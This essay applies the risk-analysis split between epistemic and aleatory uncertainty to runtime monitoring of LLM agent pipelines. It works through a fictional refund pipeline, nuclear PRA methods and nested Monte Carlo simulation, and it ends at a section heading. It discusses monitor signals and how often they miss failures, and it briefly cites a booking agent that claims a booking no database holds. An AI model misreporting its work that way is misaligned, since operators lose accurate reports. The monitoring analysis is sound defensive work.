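# Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty in the runtime monitoring of LLM agent pipelines: which failures more data can reduce

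## Agent pipelines, runtime monitors and the two kinds of uncertainty

Risk analysts separate two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Aleatory uncertainty concerns an outcome that the chosen model treats as random, and analysts do not expect further information to remove it. The word aleatory comes from the Latin for a dice game, and dice are still the usual example, including in the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). Studying fair dice more closely does not reveal the result of the next throw. One machine part can involve both kinds of uncertainty. Lecture slides from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treat the number of times a safety relief valve operates before it fails as an aleatory quantity. Uncertainty about the valve's underlying failure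 rate is epistemic, because engineers can reduce it by testing more valves.

The distinction between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty helps people predict when more data is worth having. This is attractive to those who supervise software built on large language models (LLMs), since a system that lacks a fact can often look it up. It is less clear whether the distinction applies to language models as it does to valves, because a single sentence of model output can reflect both a missing fact and a random choice.

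### Pipelines, runs and trajectories

An LLM agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The model writes a request to use a tool, such as a database search, and the program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. An agent pipeline is a system in which one or more agents carry out a task in steps, using tools and passing results to later steps. A run is one execution of the pipeline on one input, and a trajectory is the record of the actions and observations in a run.

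*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a run as a random process. At each step, the agent draws an action from a probability distribution that depends on the state of its environment and its last observation. A tool or user then returns an observation, also drawn from a probability distribution, and a fixed rule updates the state. The state consists of the interaction log, which the agent can read in full, and the database behind the tools, which it can see only through its own queries.

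Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's trajectory from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. A trajectory can look successful even though the task failed. For example, a booking agent may write that it has booked the flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

### A refund pipeline and four ways it can fail

An imaginary online shop automates its refunds with four agents. Agent 1 reads the customer's message and writes down what the customer wants. Agent 2 uses tools to look up the order and the refund policy. Agent 3 decides whether to pay a refund and how much. Agent 4 reviews the decision before the shop sends any money.

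A customer writes that "the headphones" from her last order are broken and asks for a refund. The problem is that her request is ambiguous, because the order included two pairs, one at $40 and one at $120. Agent 1 picks the more expensive pair, and nothing later in the pipeline revisits that choice.

The second failure is an outdated policy. On Monday the shop cut its return period from 60 days to 30, but the index that agent 2 searches still holds the old page. Agent 3 applies that page correctly. Agent 4 reads the same page and approves a refund that the shop does not owe.

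Another customer returns a jacket with its tags cut off, under a policy that accepts goods "in resalable condition". The shop's staff would give a refund. Given the same message, order and policy each time, agent 3 refunds the customer in seven runs out of ten and refuses in three.

Finally, the lookup tool sometimes returns stale data. The order service answers most queries from the live database and a few from a copy that lags by several hours. Occasionally agent 2 receives an order marked as unrefunded although the shop refunded it that morning, and it refunds the customer a second time.

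The setting is realistic. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026. Some of the tests used τ-bench, a simulated customer-service benchmark in which agents issue refunds and change bookings. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, though the newest models committed far fewer violations overall.

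They also ran each task five times to check whether the result changed. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word, to zero. Results still varied, which they put down to causes such as rounding in floating-point arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers. Reasoning models offer no temperature setting, so ordinary random sampling may explain part of their variation. The consistency score for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and agent 3, which is right about the jacket seven times in ten, would score 0.16. Consistency was low across the models, including recent ones. For customers, the effect compounds over repeated runs. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of success on each run has only about a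 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

### What a runtime monitor can read

A runtime monitor watches a run as it happens and decides whether it should continue, ask, retry, stop or go to a person. In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this use of an uncertainty signal "runtime control" and distinguish it from diagnosis, which ranks or flags cases without deciding what happens next. The supervision layer in *AgentTether* (2026) runs checks at two points: after a tool has run but before the agent receives the result, and after the agent has written a reply but before the system accepts it. In the refund pipeline, the first point would fall between the order service and agent 2, and the second between agent 3's decision and the payment.

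*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) covers 95 failures of multi-agent systems, and in most of them the trajectory already contained enough evidence to stop the run. The systems detected the problem in only about a third of runs, and even then their response never cleared the error. Because the sample contains only failures, it cannot show how often similar evidence appears in successful runs, and a monitor that stops too many of those is of little use.

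Monitors can draw on five main signals, which differ in the access they need and in what they cost.

| Signal | What the monitor reads | Access and extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How probable the model rated each word or word fragment that it produced | The model's probabilities; no extra calls |
| Agreement among samples | Whether repeated runs on one input take the same actions or reach the same outcome | Text output only; several further runs |
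| Stated confidence | The model's own estimate that its answer or run succeeded | Text output only; about one further call |
| Internal activations | Patterns in the network's intermediate computations, which a small trained classifier (a probe) interprets | The inside of the model; very little computation |
| Tool errors and other step records | Failed or repeated calls, malformed results, delays | The pipeline's own logs; very little computation |

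The first signal is often unavailable because most frontier models do not consistently provide probabilities, as Oh and colleagues note. Activations are even harder to obtain for anyone who uses a model through a provider. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) surveyed the literature and found no study of whether probes trained on factual questions can also predict wrong actions in long runs with tools.

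Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared token probabilities, agreement and stated confidence on five models and four sets of tool-use tasks. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The averages were 0.628 for token probabilities, 0.691 for stated confidence and 0.705 for agreement on actions, even with the best variant picked afterwards for each model and task set, which inflates the results for every method. Seemingly minor choices about how to compute a score had large effects. For one model on telecom support tasks, averaging a probability score over all turns gave an AUROC of 0.725, while using the first turn alone gave 0.228, far worse than chance. For a model that succeeded on only 11% of the telecom tasks, one agreement score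 had an AUROC of just 0.342, because most of its comparisons were between failed runs. Bouchard and Chauhan also scored runs only after they had finished, so their results are not evidence that acting on a score during a run would help.

Monitors that read step records catch a different set of faults. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that learns only from healthy runs and needs about 200 microseconds per step. Across nine collections of runs with real tools, it caught between 48% and 100% of the cases in which an agent got stuck in a loop. When Dubey gave the agent a wrong document, the monitor caught between 0% and 20% of cases. Extra checks on the content of tool results caught more corruption, but made no difference where the corruption left the text of the results unchanged. Dubey concludes that detecting wrong but plausible values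 requires an outside reference. The shop's old policy page and stale order record are both faults of this kind, because each is well formed, arrives on time and triggers no error.

### Why the kind of uncertainty matters to a monitor

A low score is a sign that something may be wrong, and the appropriate response depends on the kind of uncertainty behind it. Epistemic uncertainty is a reason to seek information by asking the customer, searching for a newer policy, or passing the case to someone who knows. Aleatory uncertainty is a reason for tolerance, redundancy or a safety margin. NRC rules for nuclear plants often take this second approach, and the NRC describes them as adding safety margins and "defense-in-depth", meaning several layers of protection.

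For the jacket, redundancy would mean running agent 3 three times and taking the majority decision. If the three runs err independently, this raises the chance of the right answer from 70% to about 78%. A margin would mean paying small claims without argument and sending large ones to a person. Mixing up the responses wastes money or does harm. Searching for more policy documents will not steady a decision that varies between runs even though the agent already has the document. If ten runs all read the old policy page, a majority vote will not help, because they will agree on the wrong answer.

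The outdated policy looks epistemic and the changing decision looks aleatory. The other two failures are harder to classify. Lin and colleagues list an underspecified request under aleatory uncertainty, yet their remedy is to ask the customer for clarification, and the answer supplies new information. They treat noise from a tool as aleatory from the agent's point of view at that step, but observe that the agent can sometimes reduce it by repeating the query or checking another source, which blurs the boundary between the two kinds. Risk analysts have long disputed how far such labels depend on the analyst's choice of model.

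Nuclear engineers apply the distinction in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Analysts ask three questions, which the National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* takes from a 1981 definition of risk by Kaplan and Garrick: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? They begin with an initiating event that disturbs normal operation. An event tree then branches according to whether each safety system works or fails, and a fault tree shows how each system could fail. Every path through the event tree is an accident sequence. NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes three levels of analysis. In the first, analysts estimate the frequency of each sequence that ends in damage to the reactor core and add up the frequencies. The other two cover the release of radioactivity and the harm it does. For the refund pipeline, a policy change could be the initiating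 event, with one branch for whether agent 2 finds the new page and another for whether agent 4 notices an old date. Modern assessments add a fourth question, which appears in NRC's *Level 3 PRA Project*: how confident are the analysts in the first three answers? According to NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, the PRA model itself reflects aleatory uncertainty, while epistemic uncertainty concerns the model's form, parameters and completeness.

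A monitor that uses confidence scores also needs them to be calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches observed success. Of all the refunds to which the monitor gives 80% confidence, for example, 80% should turn out right. Formally, Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p, where c is the stated confidence and Y is 1 for a success. The usual test sorts cases into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. Passing this test does not prove that a score is useful. As Lin and colleagues point out, a constant score equal to the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish good cases from bad ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had become noticeably better calibrated, but that their ability to tell their own successes from their failures had generally improved on τ-bench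 and not on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks. Good calibration at each step also does not guarantee good calibration for the run as a whole.

A calibrated 80% also does not explain the remaining 20%. The score can be the same whether the policy page is out of date or agent 3 decides such cases differently from run to run. The shop needs to know which of its four failures more data would reduce, and what kind of data. It could be a reply from the customer, the current policy page, a second query to the order service, or the recorded outcomes of a thousand past runs. The shop could use those thousand outcomes to estimate quite precisely how often agent 3 misjudges a jacket without tags, but agent 3 would keep misjudging it just as often until somebody used them to change the pipeline.

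## How risk analysis defines the distinction

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) gave the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty the mathematical form that nuclear analysts still use. They called the two kinds frequency and probability.

### Probability of frequency

Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the answers to the three questions of PRA, written as a set of triplets (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ) of scenario, probability and damage. They object to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000 and a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 both give an expected loss of $10.

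Anyone who receives such a list will ask how confident the analyst is in the probabilities. To clarify this question, Kaplan and Garrick separate two ideas that are both called probability. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, such as the share of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, and it is a definite number even if the trials are only imagined. A probability, in their usage, is a degree of belief, which they measure by comparison with a lottery basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has that a blind draw will produce a coupon numbered 632 or lower.

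An analyst who does not know a frequency φ can therefore state a probability distribution over it, p(φ). This is the "probability of frequency", and the triplets become (sᵢ, pᵢ(φᵢ), xᵢ). The probability that the event happens on the next trial is the average of φ, weighted by belief:

P(next) = ∫ φ p(φ) dφ

The distribution contains more information than this single number, since many distributions have the same average. Suppose one shop knows that agent 3 misjudges jackets at a rate of exactly 0.3, while another thinks the rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4. Both shops give the next run a 30% chance of error, but they differ about longer sequences. If runs are independent given the rate, the first shop puts the chance of ten errors in a row at about 6 in a million, and the second at about 52 in a million.

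The variation in outcomes at a given φ is aleatory, and the distribution p(φ) represents epistemic uncertainty. The NRC training lecture *Uncertainty and Uncertainties* presents this as the usual convention for nuclear plants.

One step in Kaplan and Garrick's method converts real differences among plants into uncertainty about one plant's fixed rate. To estimate how often the turbine trips at a particular plant, they propose starting with the records of similar plants and drawing a curve of how the rate varies among them. That curve serves as the analyst's initial belief about the plant in question, which the analyst then updates with the plant's own record using Bayes' theorem.

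Kaplan and Garrick also hold that risk is relative to the observer. Their example is a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. Before he knew about the snake, he would have said that reaching in was safe, while anyone who knew about it would have disagreed. They add that two rational observers with the same evidence must arrive at the same distribution, so risk is not a matter of taste.

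### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

In the 1980s, Vesely and Rasmuson called the two kinds of uncertainty "physical variability" and "knowledge uncertainty", according to *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* (Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2022). Vesely and Rasmuson also divided knowledge uncertainty into three parts, which nuclear regulators still use. In *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, Paté-Cornell (1996) examined how much uncertainty analysis a decision needs. She described six levels of sophistication in the treatment of uncertainty, drawing on both deterministic and probabilistic methods. A full "two-tier" analysis, which keeps the two kinds of uncertainty separate throughout, can be complex and costly, so she also discussed when it is justified.

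The NRC's current guidance is *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (NUREG-1855 Revision 1; Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017). It concentrates on the three parts of epistemic uncertainty because the event trees and fault trees already represent aleatory uncertainty.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in a model whose form analysts accept. A common model assumes that a standby component fails at a constant rate, which leaves one number to estimate. Data are often sparse because failures are rare. In NRC figures for US plants, explosive valves failed in 3 of 713 trials and emergency diesel generators failed in 214 of 75,452. The observed rates are similar, at 0.42% and 0.28%, but the rate for the valves is far less certain because it is based on only three failures. Analysts can also need judgment to read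 the records because, as Drouin and colleagues point out, it is not always clear from a maintenance log whether a fault would have stopped a component from doing its job.

Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree about which model to use, for example to describe how a reactor coolant pump's seals behave once they lose cooling. Analysts usually choose one model and check how much the results change under another. They can sometimes measure a model's error directly. The NRC lecture compares a formula for how fast fire spreads along cables with experimental results. The ratio of actual to predicted speed had a median of about 15, with 5th and 95th percentiles of about 4 and 57. Because the error is so large and almost always in the same direction, analysts need a better formula as well as a wider margin.

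Regulators may also accept a "consensus model", which has a published basis, has passed peer review and is widely used. According to Drouin and colleagues, adopting one essentially removes the need to address the model uncertainty. This rule is sensible for settling arguments in a licensing review, but a model that experts agree on can still be inaccurate.

Completeness uncertainty concerns failure modes that the analysis leaves out.

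Drouin and colleagues concede that no precise line separates parameter uncertainty from model uncertainty, since changing a parameter can amount to a subtle change in the model's form. In the example of the shop's stale order records, the share of queries that reach the lagging copy is a parameter. Uncertainty about whether those queries are scattered at random or come in bursts when the service is busy is model uncertainty, but an engineer could turn it into parameter uncertainty by adding a parameter for burstiness.

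### Three views of what the distinction describes

These definitions leave open whether aleatory uncertainty exists in the world or only in the analysis. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (*Structural Safety*, 2026), Li, Valdebenito and colleagues place aleatory uncertainty in the world, as a property of the structure, and epistemic uncertainty in the observer. Their argument starts from the variation in loads and materials. More wind data would improve an engineer's description of the wind but would not make the wind less variable. Because data reduce the observer's uncertainty but not the variation, the two have different sources, and an analysis that blends them can mislead.

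Their worked example is a structure that fails when the load exceeds its resistance. Resistance has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, and both follow normal distributions. With Φ as the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, the failure probability is

P = Φ(−(50 − 20) / √(10² + 4²)) ≈ 0.0027

This figure reflects only aleatory uncertainty. An engineer who is unsure of the means and standard deviations has a range of failure probabilities rather than a single one. If the true mean resistance were 45, for instance, the probability would be about 0.010, nearly four times as high.

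Teaching materials also commonly describe aleatoric uncertainty as intrinsic. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Uncertainty Classification* does so and gives next year's flow in the Amazon as an example.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that data leave the variation unchanged. This is true of the distribution of strength across all structures of one design, but an engineer could test the strength of a single structure. The NRC lecture has a similar example about cracks in a weld, whose growth depends on local conditions such as copper content. Those conditions follow a statistical distribution at a randomly sampled location, but someone could in principle discover them at a specific one. *Robustness of RISMC Insights under Alternative Aleatory/Epistemic Uncertainty Classifications* (Unwin, Eslinger and Johnson, 2012) observes that outside quantum physics, "irreducible" is more a matter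 of practicality than of principle. A defender can reply that the engineer was asking about the whole population, but the variation then depends on which population the engineer chose.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, accept this consequence. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory if the modeller does not. They define the terms this way because analysts use the labels to find out which uncertainties they could reduce, and that depends on their model and their means as well as on the world. The labels still affect the calculation, because epistemic uncertainty can make random events dependent on one another, and an analyst who labels it wrongly may miss the dependence. For example, the second shop's ten errors in a row are about nine times as likely as the first shop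 would calculate, because one unknown rate governs all ten runs.

One objection to this definition is that it gives the modeller too much freedom. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reviewed a method for assessing earthquake hazard and found that equally legitimate models divide the same total uncertainty differently into epistemic and aleatory parts. If a decision depends on the epistemic part, two competent analysts can reach different decisions because they chose different models. The report therefore recommends that analysts explain their choice of model whenever the distinction affects a decision. A second objection is that the definition relies on what the modeller happens to notice, and explaining the choice does not fully address this. An operator who never thought of checking the date on a policy page would have to class the resulting errors as random.

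Subjectivists go further and hold that all uncertainty is lack of knowledge. In their view, a probability always expresses someone's degree of belief, and a person who knew more would give a different number. This is as true of the next coin toss as of a failure rate, so they see no separate, aleatory kind of uncertainty. Apostolakis took this position in *Science* in 1990. *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty* (Flage, Aven and colleagues, 2014) quotes his remark that distinctions between probabilities are "merely for our convenience in investigating complex phenomena". Some ecologists take a similar view. Bensi and colleagues describe a scheme that classifies inherent randomness as epistemic uncertainty, on the grounds that processes look random only because people lack information about them.

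Winkler (1996), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessment*, writes that at a basic level "uncertainty is uncertainty". He grants that the distinction draws attention to real questions about how to structure a model, assign probabilities, gather information and test sensitivity, but he would rather address those questions directly than by sorting uncertainty into types. He also argues that using observed frequencies still requires judgment, because it depends on subjective assumptions.

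Critics reply that a single probability does not show what knowledge it is based on. *The role of epistemic uncertainty in risk analysis* argues that the Bayesian practice of representing every uncertainty by one distribution blurs variability with lack of information. Flage and colleagues point out that two analysts may both assign an event a probability of 0.3, even though one has abundant data and reliable models and the other has hardly any data and relies on strong assumptions. This difference matters more when someone other than the analyst makes the decision, as is usually the case, so they recommend reporting the background knowledge along with the probability. The same reasoning applies to a runtime monitor, which produces a score that a member of staff may have to act on.

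A subjectivist can accept this advice without agreeing that there are two kinds of uncertainty. Kaplan and Garrick define probability as belief, yet they keep a separate distribution over the unknown frequency. A subjectivist and a follower of Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen can therefore do the same calculation and disagree only about what to call its parts.

Structural engineers are also still debating what a failure probability means after more than 50 years of use, according to *Interpretation of probability in structural safety* (Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues, 2025). Some read it as the average number of failures in a group of similar structures, and others as a degree of belief. It can also be read as a "nominal" figure, conditional on a model and the available observations. On the nominal reading, probability theory keeps the figures consistent with the model and the evidence, and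 an engineer need not expect the calculated probability to match the observed rate of collapse. Li and colleagues, writing in the same journal later that year, nevertheless describe aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure.

### A covered coin, a number generator and an earthquake

Suppose a player will win $10 for correctly calling a coin toss. A call is worth $5 on average, both before the toss and after the coin has landed under somebody's hand. Anyone who thinks randomness is a property of the world must say that the uncertainty changed from aleatory to epistemic when the coin landed, but a subjectivist would say it didn't change. For Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, the answer depends on whether the player has a way to look at the coin.

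The distinction affects whether to gather information before deciding, because looking at the coin is worth up to $5 once it has landed and nothing before the toss. The National Academies panel uses the coin to argue that the distinction is irrelevant to decisions, since a rational person would bet the same way before and after the toss. This is correct about the bet but not about whether to look first. A runtime monitor often has the same choice between acting now and gathering more information.

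A pseudo-random number generator is harder to classify. This program uses a fixed rule to compute a random-looking sequence from a starting number, called the seed, so the same seed always produces the same sequence. Suppose a generator with a 32-bit seed, which has about 4.3 billion possible values, prints simulated coin tosses. Each toss rules out roughly half of the remaining seeds, so usually only one fits after slightly more than 32 tosses. An observer who knows the rule and has enough computing power can then predict every later toss. No record of past tosses would let the observer do this with a fair physical coin.

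Nothing inside the program is random, so if randomness is a fact about the world, the uncertainty was epistemic from the start. Under the modeller's definition, it is epistemic for an observer who can search the seeds, but aleatory for someone who models the output as independent tosses and cannot find the seed. The second person would use the tosses only to confirm that heads come up about half the time. The same data reduce different uncertainties for the two people because their models differ.

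Earthquake engineers use ground-motion models to predict how strongly a site will shake, given facts such as an earthquake's size and distance. Suppose that the logarithm of the shaking has a variance of 0.49 across a region, of which 0.16 comes from lasting differences between sites. In a simple model that ignores those differences, the whole 0.49 is aleatory. In a site-specific model, 0.33 of the same total is aleatory, and the other 0.16 is epistemic until somebody measures the site.

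Liou and Abrahamson (2024), in *The Role of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimations in Seismic Safety Decision Making*, define aleatory variability as variability from effects that the model omits, and epistemic uncertainty as scientific uncertainty about effects that it includes. An engineer can therefore make epistemic uncertainty look smaller just by using a cruder model, so a narrow epistemic range can mean that the model omits a great deal. They also show that the true hazard generally lies outside the epistemic range stated for a highly simplified model, although people commonly assume it lies inside.

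Dividing uncertainty into epistemic and aleatory does not affect the average hazard, which is what most building codes use. The National Academies panel argued that decisions should rest on this average if it is unlikely to change during the life of a project. If new evidence may change it, a cautious design can be worthwhile, because strengthening a finished building is expensive, while learning that it was stronger than necessary brings only a modest gain. By this argument, the current size of the epistemic uncertainty matters less than how much future evidence might reduce the total uncertainty.

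### The sampling seed of a language model

An LLM computes a probability for every possible next word fragment, and the program around it usually picks one using a pseudo-random generator. With the same seed, input and arithmetic, an engineer could reproduce agent 3's decision exactly, although in practice the arithmetic can also vary.

If aleatory uncertainty must be a fact about the world, uncertainty about a seed the program has already chosen is not aleatory, just as it is not for a coin that has landed but is still covered. For Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, the label depends on who is analysing the system. A shop that rents its model from a provider that does not disclose the seed cannot reduce the uncertainty, and can treat agent 3's decisions as random draws. An engineer who runs the model on the company's own machines and logs the seed could call the same uncertainty epistemic. To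 a subjectivist, the unknown seed is missing knowledge, and treating it as a random draw is a convenient way to estimate how often each decision occurs.

Knowing the seed would do little for the monitor, however. The monitor would ordinarily use it to run agent 3, which would produce a decision the monitor would have received anyway, and the seed does not reveal whether that decision is correct. Fixing the seed would make agent 3 make the same decision whenever it gets the same message about a jacket, so repeated runs would no longer split into seven refunds and three refusals. But customers write different messages, and if a given seed leads to unrelated choices on different messages, agent 3 would still misjudge about three in ten such customers. An operator who looked only at repeated runs would think the randomness was gone, although the failure rate was the same.

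### A working definition

For runtime monitoring, the distinction can be defined by what information is available in time, without settling what randomness ultimately is. A modelling frame specifies the quantity of interest, the inputs and variables the model distinguishes, and the population of cases. For a monitor, the frame should also list the information obtainable before the decision, such as a customer's reply or the result of a second query to the order service. Within that frame, uncertainty about the quantity is epistemic to the extent that the listed information can be expected to reduce it. The remainder is aleatory if the model treats it as random variation between cases.

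Let Y be the outcome, x what the monitor already knows, and W the information it could obtain. The variance of Y then has two parts:

Var(Y | x) = Var(E[Y | x, W] | x) + E[Var(Y | x, W) | x]

The first part is the variance the monitor can expect W to remove, and the second is the variance it can expect to remain. In the headphones example, let Y be 1 if the customer means the $120 pair and 0 if she means the other. If the two are equally likely, the variance is 0.25, and a clear reply from her would remove all of it. If the frame allows only her first message, and the model treats customers who write such messages as a random population, the whole 0.25 is aleatory. Lin and colleagues could therefore class an ambiguous request as aleatory based on the message alone and still recommend asking the customer, because her reply would add information.

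In the jacket example, let Y be 1 if agent 3 decides correctly and 0 otherwise. At a success rate of 0.7, the variance of Y is 0.21, and another copy of the same policy would not reduce it. Past runs could improve the estimate of the success rate, but that is a different quantity from the next outcome, so the frame has to specify which quantity is uncertain.

Machine-learning researchers measure epistemic uncertainty in different ways. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* contrasts two of them. One is mutual information, the expected drop in uncertainty about an outcome from learning which model is true. The other, proposed by Wimmer and colleagues, falls as the set of possible models shrinks. The two can move in opposite directions. If every bias of a coin from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the mutual information with the next toss is about 0.28 bits. If a learner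 then rules out everything except a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails, and finds these equally likely, mutual information rises to its maximum of 1 bit, even though only two models remain. Mutual information better suits a monitor that must decide whether to obtain one more fact, because it measures how much the fact would reveal about the outcome.

Some missing facts cannot be learned within the frame, even though they do not vary at random. Suppose nobody at the shop can confirm before the deadline whether the policy page is current. No search will reduce this uncertainty in the present frame, but it is epistemic in a wider frame that allows more time or access to more people. The monitor should not treat it as random variation. The page is either right for every customer who depends on it that day or wrong for all of them, so the errors will not average out over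 many refunds.

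## Computing the two separately, and testing whether the labels matter

Risk analysts usually separate the two kinds of uncertainty with nested Monte Carlo simulation. An ordinary Monte Carlo simulation estimates the probability of an event by drawing a model's uncertain inputs at random many times and counting how often the event occurs. In the nested version, an outer loop draws the quantities that the analyst does not know, such as a failure rate, and an inner loop draws random outcomes given those quantities.

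### An outer loop over failure rates and an inner loop over runs

Suppose the online shop handles 100 refunds a day and does not know how often its pipeline gets one wrong. Its staff give the failure rate a 50% chance of being 1%, a 30% chance of being 3% and a 20% chance of being 10%. They also assume that runs are independent once the rate is fixed. The simulation has four steps:

1. The outer loop draws one of the three failure rates, using the staff's probabilities.
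2. With that rate held fixed, the inner loop simulates 10,000 days of 100 runs and counts the wrong refunds on each day.
3. The program stores those 10,000 counts as one distribution, separate from the others.
4. The program goes back to step 1 and repeats the process, perhaps 1,000 times.

The result is a distribution of daily wrong refunds for each possible rate. If the rate is 1%, about nine days in ten have two or fewer wrong refunds. If it is 10%, most days have between 5 and 15. The spread within each distribution is aleatory uncertainty, and the differences between distributions are epistemic uncertainty.

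Analysts summarise such a family with phrases like "the 95th epistemic percentile of the aleatory mean". The aleatory mean is the average over the inner loop, here 1, 3 or 10 wrong refunds a day. The 95th epistemic percentile is the value that this average does not exceed in 95% of the outer draws. That value is 10, because a fifth of the draws have the highest rate. The shop can therefore be at least 95% confident that its long-run average is no more than 10 wrong refunds a day. A single day could still be worse, since at the 10% rate the 95th percentile of the daily count is 15.

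Pooling all the simulated days gives an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.4 wrong refunds a day, so the pooled probability that the next refund is wrong is 3.4%.

Pooling the two uncertainties and separating them can lead to different decisions. NRC's *Technical Basis for the Use of Probabilistic Fracture Mechanics in Regulatory Applications* (2022) gives an invented example of a pipe that may rupture, with 1,000 outer-loop draws and 10,000 inner-loop draws for each. The pooled probability of rupture is 0.046, which would satisfy a limit of 0.05. But the estimated probabilities for individual outer draws range from 0 to 0.99, and about 17% are above 0.05. An engineer who kept the loops separate would report about 83% confidence that the pipe meets the limit, and a regulator might find that too low.

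Even the 83% is probably optimistic, as NRC acknowledges, because it ignores the error from using a finite number of draws. A short inner loop can also make simulation noise look like epistemic uncertainty about the failure rate. If the shop simulated only 100 runs for each outer draw, a true failure rate of 3% would give estimates with a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points.

The main drawback of nesting is the number of model runs it needs, which is 10 million in the pipe example. Analysts can replace a slow model with a fast statistical approximation, but the approximation adds errors. Few teams could afford millions of real runs of an LLM pipeline, so most would also have to use an approximation in the inner loop, such as the constant failure rates above.

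### Probability boxes

Some analysts would refuse to give the three failure rates probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, on the grounds that someone who does not know the rate has no basis for such precise beliefs. They can use a probability box, or p-box, instead. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, define it as the class of distributions that lie between two bounds:

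F_low(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ F_high(x)

F(x) is the probability of a result of x or less. If the shop will say only that its failure rate is between 1% and 10%, the probability of at most three wrong refunds in a day lies between 0.8% and 98%. The shop then cannot calculate a pooled failure probability or an epistemic percentile, because both require weights on the possible rates.

A p-box avoids false precision, but bounds this wide rarely settle a decision. Analysts can also use intervals in nested simulation, where the outer loop covers a range of values without weighting them. *Mixed aleatory-epistemic uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis* (2019) compares an interval version with a Bayesian one on a model of a jet engine's air system.

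### Relabelling the inputs of a weld model

Before running a nested simulation, an analyst must decide which loop each input belongs in. This choice is often a matter of judgment, and some analysts consider it unimportant if it doesn't affect the conclusions. Unwin and colleagues at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested whether the choice affects the conclusions.

They used a simplified model of a weld in a pipe connected to a reactor's pressurizer, the vessel that controls the pressure of the cooling water. The model calculates when a crack starts, how deep it is after 60 years and what internal pressure would then rupture the weld. A low rupture pressure means the weld is weak.

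The labels are harder to choose for the weld model than for a conventional PRA, whose event trees and fault trees already represent the aleatory part. The weld model consists mostly of deterministic physical equations, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from its inputs, and an analyst could argue for either label on many of them.

Unwin and colleagues ran the model under eight assignments of the labels:

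| Case | What the outer (epistemic) loop drew |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; all the main inputs were aleatory |
| 2 | All the main inputs |
| 3 | Residual stress (left in the metal by welding) and flow stress (a measure of the metal's strength) |
| 4 | Both stresses, plus one exponent each from the equations for crack initiation and crack growth |
| 5 | The two exponents only |
| 6 | Residual stress only |
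| 7 | Flow stress only |
| 8 | Parameters of the distributions of the two stresses; the stresses themselves were aleatory |

A few quantities, such as the position of the crack around the pipe, stayed in the inner loop in every case. Across the first seven cases, each input kept the same probability distribution and only its label changed. Case 8 needed somewhat different distributions because it made their parameters uncertain. Each case had 3,000 outer draws and 3,000 inner draws per outer draw, which gave 9 million rupture pressures.

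When Unwin and colleagues pooled the 9 million rupture pressures in each case, the distributions were nearly identical. In each of the first seven cases, between 96.17% and 96.26% of the simulated welds cracked within 60 years. About 17% of the pooled rupture pressures were zero, meaning the crack had gone all the way through the wall.

Once they kept the loops separate, the results diverged. They averaged the rupture pressures within each outer draw and examined how these averages varied across draws. A cautious engineer might base a decision on the level that the average exceeds with 95% probability, which is the 5th epistemic percentile of the aleatory mean. This level differed by more than 30 MPa between cases, about twice the 15.5 MPa operating pressure assumed in the model. The distributions fell into two groups, depending mainly on whether they treated residual stress as aleatory.

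Unwin and colleagues also looked for a cautious measure less sensitive to the labels. They considered the 5th epistemic percentile of the 5th aleatory percentile, but so many rupture pressures were zero that comparisons at this level meant little. The 25th percentile of the 25th percentile varied less than the threshold based on means, but still too much for them to call it robust.

### Why the pooled results agreed and the thresholds did not

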